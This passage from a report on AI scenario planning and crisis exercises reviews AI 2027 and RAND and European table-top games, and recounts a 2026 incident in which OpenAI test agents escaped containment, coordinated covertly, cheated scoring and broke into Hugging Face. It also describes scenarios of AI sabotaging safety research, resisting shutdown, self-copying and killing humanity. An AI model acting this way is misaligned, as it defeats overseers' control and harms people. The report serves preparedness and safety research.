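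All three groups think governments should prepare for both a slowdown and continued progress. The British and CFG scenarios also include AI that speeds up its own development, so a plan that depends on steady progress would fail in some of the scenarios in either set.

They differ more on who would gain from a slowdown. In CFG's scenario The Plateau, American investment stalls, Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 small, cheap systems run locally in many languages. In the British Slow Burn, China gains because it has the factories and energy to compete on price. A British minister who read only The Plateau might pay for home-grown models, expecting them to find a market, and miss the risk in Slow Burn that they could lose to cheaper Chinese ones.

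## AI 2027: one detailed story as a planning tool

The British and CFG scenarios sketch several futures in outline, while *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes one in great detail. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI that can do AI research leads by the end of 2027 to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance.

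AI 2027 invites readers to write alternatives to its story. But its stated goal is predictive accuracy, which most scenario planners don't aim for, so it is fair to judge the story as a forecast too.

### The story and its two endings

In AI 2027, the leading American company, called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI's help. In mid-2026, the Chinese government starts to merge the research of China's AI companies. Early in 2027, when AI can almost automate coding, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, which are the numbers needed to run it, and the American lead shrinks. Each generation of AI then speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence arrives in December.

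In the scenario, the AI acquires goals that differ from those of its makers. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, the company carries on. The AI designs successors that share its goals, takes over more and more government work, and builds a robot economy that can run without people. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which happens to work. Humanity survives, though a few people may hold most of the power.

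### How the group wrote it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. The authors worked through the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that story and started again. They drew on about 25 table-top exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The authors wrote the race ending first. They then tried to write a hopeful ending from the same starting point, in which the world could slow down for longer than a few months, but Lifland says they couldn't find political assumptions for it that seemed realistic. To write the story, they had to work out who would agree to what, whereas a planner with a grid of scenarios can give "global cooperation" a high score without doing so.

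The group also published forecasts of computing power, security, the AI's goals, the dates of key milestones and the speed of progress after them. The story was only partly based on these forecasts. It used the figures for computing power more or less directly. The forecast of dates came late, when changing the year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so it mostly explained a choice the group had already made.

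### How likely the authors thought it was

AI 2027 uses 2027 because it was roughly its authors' most likely single year. A forecaster's most likely year can come before her median, the year by which the chance passes 50 percent. Suppose she gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, all earlier years together 10 percent, and 2028 and 2029 15 percent each. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees only a 30 percent chance that the event will happen by the end of that year, and her median is 2029. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive work, was 2028 when the story came out. It later moved to about 2030.

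The details are much less likely than the outline. AI 2027 had to give its AI a particular set of goals, for instance, and Lifland recalls that he and his coauthors put the chance of the one they chose at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved this. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the more likely option will leave it out, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. He thinks the published story probably has too few surprises.

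### What one path offers that several sketches don't

A detailed scenario shows how one event leads to another, which makes it easier to see where someone could intervene. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's security lags behind the value of its models, which makes the theft of the weights possible. The theft narrows OpenBrain's lead, and the narrow lead makes the committee reluctant to slow down. A planner can ask what it would take to protect the weights a year earlier, or what evidence the committee would need before it voted. Kahn wanted scenarios to prompt questions like these, which a security score of 1 out of 5 doesn't do.

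Other writers can change one part of the story and see what follows. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has three American companies within a month of one another instead of one clear leader, and an AI that resists being shut down. It keeps the original dates because changing too much at once would make the two stories hard to compare. But it also makes AI more persuasive and slightly easier to align with human aims, and the American government more competent, so a reader can't be sure which change caused which result.

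Some people submitted alternative scenarios, but Lifland found them less exciting than he had expected given how much attention AI 2027 received.

### Playing the scenario

The group also runs the story as a table-top exercise. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen people with experience in fields including AI and national security. One played the American president, another his chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI improved at the pace of the published story. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that would put its own survival before the good of humanity.

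Adler says the role gave him an interesting view of what a misaligned AI would have to do to succeed, though he points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. A player who tried two other versions found that the set-up largely decided the result. In one, a competent American government that was worried about AI led a pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried party but had less leverage, and the AIs won easily. Another player thought the game master had too little time to judge unusual strategies properly, and that a similar 90-minute game had taught about as much as this one, which took more than six hours.

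These are a few players' impressions, and they don't show that anyone later made a better decision. The exercise also can't test the story's central claims, because the organisers set the speed of AI progress in advance and a die roll determines whether the AI is dangerous. It could show how people in these roles might react, but only if the group ran the same set-up many times, as in the experiments on simulated interaction. *Contrary Research Retreat*, another group's role-play set in a similar world, has no dice, but an AI system decides what happens after each round, so the results depend on that system's assumptions. Exercises for government officials, covered in the next section, have different aims.

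### Scoring the story against events

The authors filled the story with dated predictions so that people could check them. The table shows some of their own gradings.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
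| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI had reached that value by October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within about 2 months of each other |
| China starts to merge its AI projects in mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of it |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the quantitative measures were moving at about 65 percent of the story's pace. The pace is basically the time a measure takes to reach a given value in the story, divided by the time it really took. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story it reaches $500 billion two months later, but it really took about six months, so the pace on this measure was roughly 2 ÷ 6 = 33 percent.

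The authors then used the overall pace to adjust their dates. In the story, the rapid takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65 percent of the story's pace, it would begin after 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, in mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

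In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the group dropped its older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which it had missed badly. But it also dropped predictions about computing power for late 2025, an area it had judged mostly on pace, so the net effect isn't clear. The largest error in the new grading was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the group wondered whether it had picked a poor survey to measure this.

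### Why the grades need outside checks

The authors have been open about their mistakes, and they publish predictions that others can score, which most scenario writers don't do. But grading those predictions involves many choices, several of which change the result. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. This is sensible, but a simple average of the predictions would have given 75 percent, and the median would have given 84 percent.

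The choice of baseline can matter just as much. In early 2026, the length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the AI Futures Project's model, but at 66 percent of the pace in the line the project had originally published, which contained an error. The project also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025. It said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, because there had been real progress since then, but from a lower starting point.

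Outsiders who checked the same predictions have reached different results. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives a SWE-bench score of 80 percent for a model that the AI 2027 team scored at 74.5 percent, perhaps because they used results from different test conditions. The predicted rise was from 72 to 85 percent, so AI made 62 percent of the predicted gain by the first score and 19 percent by the second. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) had already judged AI agents to be behind schedule, but only 13 percent of the time until the story's self-improving AI had passed by then.

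It also helps to ask whether anyone else did better. In a survey of other forecasters, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench by the end of 2025, when the real figure was 81. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. The comparison suggests that the authors' errors were fairly ordinary, though they helped to write the analysis of that survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

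A good grade for 2025 is weak evidence about 2027. *AI 2027* bases its predictions through the end of 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and warns that the later part is much less certain. The grading so far has tested only those trends, not whether AI research will accelerate itself or whether an AI will hide its goals from the people training it. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly argued that nobody can score a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

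### The critics' case

Some objections concern the model behind the dates, which extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of that length takes as long as the last. Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks today and the first doubling takes 5 months. If every doubling takes 5 months, AI reaches 1,024-hour tasks after ten doublings, or 50 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, AI gets there in about 33 months, and by month 50 the formula gives tasks of infinite length. A few years of data can't easily settle which curve is right.

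Lifland accepts that critics, including the blogger titotal, found real problems, and the group changed its model. But he rejects titotal's broader view that such exercises have little value. The forecasters also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the forecast of dates, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

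The group now also extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and how fast AI companies' revenue grows. All three methods give similar dates for the automation of coding. The group finds this somewhat reassuring but concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what it already believed.

Other critics dispute the plot. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland partly agrees, since humanity only narrowly survives in the slowdown ending. But he thinks an AI that had taken over would probably not kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

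Many readers took the story as a firm prediction for 2027. Lifland blames the title in part, and in November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that their median forecasts were later. A footnote had said this from the start, but readers remember the story's biological weapon more easily than a footnote, and vivid detail makes a story seem more probable than it is. Since August 2026 the group has also stated that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, so reading them as forecasts of what will actually happen leaves out politics.

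The hardest objection to assess is that a story about a race could encourage one. An official who reads that China will steal an American model and catch up might decide to hurry. In their footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland deny that they are trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events do not happen, but the story could encourage a race even if they don't intend it to. It could also help prevent the events it predicts, if a company improves its security after reading about the theft. A grader would then count the prediction as a mistake, even though it failed because the story was useful.

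In July 2026 the group published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks should happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade. The sequel is closer to Gaston Berger's idea of a scenario as a future worth aiming at, and it makes the group's wish to influence events explicit.

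### RAND's advice on using AI forecasts

After reviewing the field, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise their plans around a single date. Governments could prepare for rapid AI progress the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

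The review found forecasting methods immature and called for independent experts to attack the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with events. It also recommended forecasting how outcomes depend on a decision. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little unless she also knows how far a particular policy would change that chance. The two endings of *AI 2027* are a rough attempt at this, since they diverge at the committee's vote. But the authors also made the safer design work in one of them, so the difference between the endings overstates the effect of the vote alone.

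Sarma and colleagues want governments to set triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. The *AI 2027* team watches for similar signs. In a discussion of the team's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member said the forecast would move much earlier if there were clear evidence that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling ever faster.

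A dated story can help planners see whether a trigger leaves enough time to act. Suppose a ministry needs 18 months to set up a team that can monitor advanced AI, and plans to start when AI automates coding. If progress runs at 75 percent of the story's pace, the AI Futures Project expects AI to automate coding in mid-2027, so the team would be ready around the end of 2028. By the same arithmetic, superintelligence, which takes 33 months in the story, would take 44 months (33 ÷ 0.75) and arrive in December 2028. The ministry would therefore need an earlier trigger, even if it thought such fast progress unlikely.

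It would also need someone to tell it when the trigger had been reached. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the figures while they compete with one another and worry about regulation.

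## Table-top exercises on AI crises

When AI progress reaches a trigger, someone has to decide what to do, perhaps within hours and on poor information. RAND rehearses such decisions in Day After AGI, a series of table-top exercises in which players act as the American president's senior security advisers. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. That averages about 27 per run, equivalent to 13 or 14 people playing for two hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

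The researchers doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly through policies it makes in advance. They expect policy to come out of particular crises, so they look for preparations that would help when one arrives.

### How RAND runs an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which 10 to 16 players meet as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which normally brings together the heads of the main departments. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate the person who holds the post. They need no preparation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything it doesn't mention stays as it is today, so players can rely on what they know about real agencies and allies.

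In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players discuss their objectives and options, then recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the scenario moves forward in time, usually to a worse situation, and the players decide again. At the end, they review their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards and ask what could have prevented the crisis.

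A note-taker records the discussion, and RAND analysts search the notes for the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the ready-made plans, or "playbooks", they wished they had. If a group spent 20 minutes arguing about whether it could switch off a fleet of delivery robots, the analysts might list a shutdown capability and a playbook for using it. They then compare several runs of the same scenario with different players, but nobody scores the decisions as right or wrong. Because the note-takers also record needs that players only imply, the final lists partly reflect the analysts' judgement.

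### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. It opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies, and other countries report similar attacks. The intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible.

What the players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected.

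| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close help at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker would be damaging. Players in every run therefore wanted a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks to their source. They also looked for actions worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, or isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

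Smith and colleagues call these responses "no-regret", but they may still have some regret in the sense used for the port's sea wall. The regrets below are invented, and terrorists are left out to keep the example small.

| Response | Regret if China did it | Regret if an AI agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 0 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 40 | 0 |
| Take only the defensive measures | 15 | 20 |

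If the advisers put the chance that China did it at 60 percent, mobilising has an expected regret of 0.4 × 100 = 40, cooperating 0.6 × 40 = 24, and the defensive measures 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17. The defensive measures are the best choice whenever the probability is between about 44 and 84 percent. If the advisers could learn the answer before acting, they could reduce their regret to zero, so at 60 percent a reliable answer would be worth up to 17 units. The players made no such calculation, but it shows why they cared so much about attribution.

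In the second turn, a week later, the advisers learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups now thought cooperation with China was vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing to be already in place. They also wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by this stage.

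Much of what they asked for would therefore have to exist before the crisis. Every group wanted to be able to shut down selected vehicles, robots and infrastructure, and doubted that the government could. Private companies, some of them foreign, own most of these systems, and a software switch might not work on a machine the attacker controls. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. Every group also wanted backups for critical infrastructure. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines or leave alone equipment the country might need.

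All four groups recommended responses that needed close coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed for that coordination. This was one of the most useful points raised, and a reader who looked only for points on which all the groups agreed would miss it.

### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

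Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario in another *Infinite Potential* report. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

The players' choices again depended on a judgement they had no good way to make. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to speed up American development or hinder China's, even at some risk to stability between the two countries. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players wanted the government to be able to check a company's claim to have AGI and to work out quickly how long a first mover's advantage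 would last. The second is much harder, because testing one model cannot show what a rival will have in two years.

In the exercise Viral Uplift, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI starts a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 players. The players disagreed about whether AI changes biological threats fundamentally or only makes existing ones worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help in any pandemic, including one unrelated to AI.

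### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same two-turn method with serving officials. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each of three countries, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

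In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The government also depends on the company's own account of how dangerous the model is, because nobody else can evaluate it reliably. The second turn introduces an open-weight competitor that is just as capable and has few safeguards. Any leverage the government had over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use, because the criminals can switch to a model that nobody can recall. A plan that relies on one company's cooperation could therefore fail in the second turn even if it worked in the first.

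The officials also debated when a wave of attacks stops being routine and becomes a national crisis. Their proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on vulnerable systems. They considered whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, even with potential adversaries, and how to use the attention and money that a crisis brings to make lasting improvements.

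The participants' first priority for preparation was a set of agreed thresholds, because without them they spent time debating what kind of event they faced instead of responding to it. They wanted a review of how exposed national systems were, since agencies without one couldn't decide what to protect first. They also wanted the government to have its own technical evaluators, and to use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. They preferred giving specific advice to the most exposed organisations over issuing broad public warnings. And they wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun.

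### Intelligence Rising

The players in the RAND exercises are all on the same side, whereas those in Intelligence Rising, a longer game that began at research centres in Cambridge and Oxford, compete in teams. Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Baidu. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible advances, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep some of these choices secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using dice for some of them. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

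*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Teams often stole one another's model weights or research secrets, and some players discovered near the end that their security had been too weak all along. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own research. When one country was about to deploy the most advanced AI, its rival sometimes attacked to prevent the deployment. Hurried agreements in the last turns usually failed. The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between states, and sometimes a pause in development before the most advanced systems were built.

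No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. This may partly reflect the game's design. Because the game has a last turn, a team that waits may lose its only chance to win, and the players face no real harm if the dice show that their AI is unsafe. Real executives would have more to lose from a disaster and could also expect to compete again next year.

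### What recurs across the exercises

In almost all of these exercises, governments couldn't judge for themselves what an AI system was or did. The players in Robot Insurgency couldn't identify the attacker, those in Two Moonshots couldn't check a company's claim, and the European officials had to trust FlowGPT's developer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments in the game kept reacting to the previous generation of AI while companies moved on to the next.

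International cooperation is the other common difficulty. Players tend to want it most after an attack has begun or when a rival is about to win, which is when it is hardest to arrange. Both findings suggest that governments should recruit technical staff and set up communication channels with other countries before a crisis.

The agreement among these exercises is weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. The RAND exercises share a method and some authors, and all of them limit the information players have. Intelligence Rising is better evidence because a different team designed it. But its rules make companies race ahead unless governments act early, and its designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. The finding that governments fall behind is therefore partly a result of the rules.

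Researchers have reached similar conclusions without running an exercise. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three scenarios and asked how the US government could detect and respond to each. They recommended triggers for response plans, more technical expertise, clearer responsibilities and fast international communication. Players later asked for all of these too. The Robot Insurgency players probably did contribute new ideas, since none of the paper's ten recommendations concerns shutting down robots and vehicles or keeping backups of power and water systems.

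### How much the exercises can show

The designers make fairly modest claims. Girven describes the goal of the RAND series as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues think games are useful for exploring a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter, but they won't judge which policies are best until they have run each scenario many more times. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching tool, though *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) also credits such games with identifying critical decisions and gaps in research.

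Like the game based on *AI 2027*, these exercises can't show that their scenarios are likely. In February 2025 NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. The main takeaway was that such misuse is a plausible near-term risk. That may be true, but the organisers had assumed it before the exercise began, so the evidence for it has to come from biology and tests of AI models.

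The fixed story also limits what players can learn about their own plans. RAND writes both turns in advance, so in Robot Insurgency the agents spread across the world no matter how well the group responded to the first attack. Intelligence Rising lets players change the story, but then much depends on the facilitator, who has to decide on the spot whether a policy the players invent works.

The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The analysts' choices are weaker evidence than officials' choices of what a real Principals Committee would want. The Intelligence Rising players came mostly from Europe and North America, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people working, or training to work, on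 AI or its governance. The facilitators found that players portrayed China as taking safety at least as seriously as the United States did, but this is weak evidence of the Chinese government's actual views.

Four runs are also a small sample. An idea that would occur to only half of all such groups would still come up in all four runs one time in 16. With dozens of ideas on the notes, some will look universal by chance. The records of Intelligence Rising are even more limited, since facilitators filled in the form describing what happened for only 17 of the 43 games. The same three people designed the game, ran it and summarised what they had learned.

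Discussion exercises leave out some of the difficulties of managing a real crisis. Players in a two-hour discussion aren't tired, and they have an expert on hand to answer questions. They can order the isolation of a data centre without finding out who has the keys. The group that worried about compromised telephones was sitting in one room, so its members didn't need telephones to talk to each other. Cygnus, whose players mostly stayed at their normal workplaces, was better at finding such problems, but it needed far more people.

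RAND could fill one of the largest gaps, the lack of a control group, with fairly little effort. Smith and colleagues plan runs of Robot Insurgency in which players can trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If RAND assigned groups at random to the old and new versions, it could compare how many groups in each version recommended acting against China before they knew who was responsible. This would test whether faster attribution changes decisions, which the players' requests for it can't show. It still wouldn't forecast how China would react. The experiments on role-play suggest that such a forecast would require people to play the Chinese side, as they do in Intelligence Rising.

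### Plans for a loss of control

Two published proposals for AI emergencies include a loss-of-control scenario, in which nobody can reliably stop or direct an AI system. Wasil and colleagues describe a company whose AI speeds up its research tenfold. The AI becomes able to copy itself and resist shutdown, but the company keeps using it for fear that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to tell. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose a government hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, inspectors inside AI companies, a response unit that can alert the president's security advisers, and regular drills.

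RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) that July, after the Robot Insurgency runs had begun but before the report on them. The study found no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. Detection depends mainly on AI developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, but a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

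Their recommendations cover three stages. To detect a loss of control, governments and developers should agree on a definition and criteria, and share information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. For escalation, developers should write protocols and practise them, while governments should consider requiring them to report incidents and should protect employees who speak out. For containment, developers should prepare measures they can apply quickly and adapt, because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough.

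These are sensible starting points for a plan, but they don't yet specify who would do what. Somani and colleagues point out that no clear threshold exists for treating a loss-of-control incident as an emergency. A usable threshold might require a developer to call a named official within an hour of finding that a model had copied itself to a computer outside the company's control. The plan would also have to specify who could order a cloud company to disconnect that computer, and what would happen if it were abroad.

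Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. A trigger therefore has to come early, when the evidence is weak and many alarms will be false. Suppose developers report 40 suspicious incidents a year and only one is serious. If an official needs half a day to check each report, the false alarms take up about 20 working days a year, which is easily manageable for a government. Disconnecting a large data centre 40 times would be far more disruptive, so that step needs a later trigger and stronger evidence.

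## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a test of crisis plans

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The damage was tiny compared with that in the table-top exercises. But the people on call didn't know that a crisis had begun, which is hard to reproduce in an exercise.

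OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the scoring.

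### Warnings before the attack

According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May one of the company's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, which the on-call staff advised did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared software service until it failed. The next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

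The responders took the service offline, closed the flaws they had found, and told the software's developer on 6 July. They followed the normal procedure for a security flaw, and it worked quickly. But nobody had established why the agents kept trying to get out. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet by another route. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance.

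OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is now adding severity-based triggers, a list of the teams that must take part, and clearer rules about who can pause a test, so the on-call staff in June probably had little guidance on these points. Suppose pausing a test costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a break-in at another company costs $10 million. If a pause would prevent the break-in, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.2 percent ($20,000 ÷ $10 million). Responders who wait until a break-in seems more likely than not are using a threshold of 50 percent, which is 250 times as high.

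### How the two companies found the link

| Date | Who knew or did what |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face over a weekend. Hugging Face detects them and cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alarm at OpenAI shows agents misusing its internal systems |
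| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company again. The two compare evidence and find the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues publish theirs |

The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from a summary by the blogger Dubach, and most later entries come from OpenAI's report.

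Identifying the attacker took nine days from the break-in, partly because each company had only some of the evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had also come across OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. When the companies were in touch on 17 July, OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, although it already knew that its agents had taken over an internal system earlier that month. A standing instruction for OpenAI to check its own tests whenever a partner reported an attack by AI agents might have saved three days.

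The attack had also begun to slow before anyone at OpenAI intervened. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had produced little that helped them cheat. Agents that were trying to keep running would have been much harder to stop. Even with full control of its own computers, OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down the last running copy from the model family involved.

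### Existing procedures and improvised measures

Hugging Face mostly followed ordinary security practice. It closed the flaws, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend coverage had been weaker.

Hugging Face had to improvise when it analysed the attack. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company sent records of the intrusion to commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready beforehand. This lesson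 is easy to check, unlike most of those from Exercise Cygnus. A table-top exercise might have missed the problem, because players would probably have assumed that the software would help them.

OpenAI improvised its independent review. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment and saw over a thousand full transcripts, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and their remit excluded the company's response to the incident. The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower early reports to give the public the basic facts sooner.

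The most important change at OpenAI is that staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about it is false. In June, tests continued unless staff had a reason to stop them. The alarms come from software that monitors the models' reasoning and actions and alerts staff to serious problems at any hour. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it already knew what to look for when it made that calculation.

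An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before reviewers intervened. In August OpenAI had said it was still building a system to end tests automatically when staff did not respond. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI had improved its ability to detect such incidents much more than its ability to respond to them.

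### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September.

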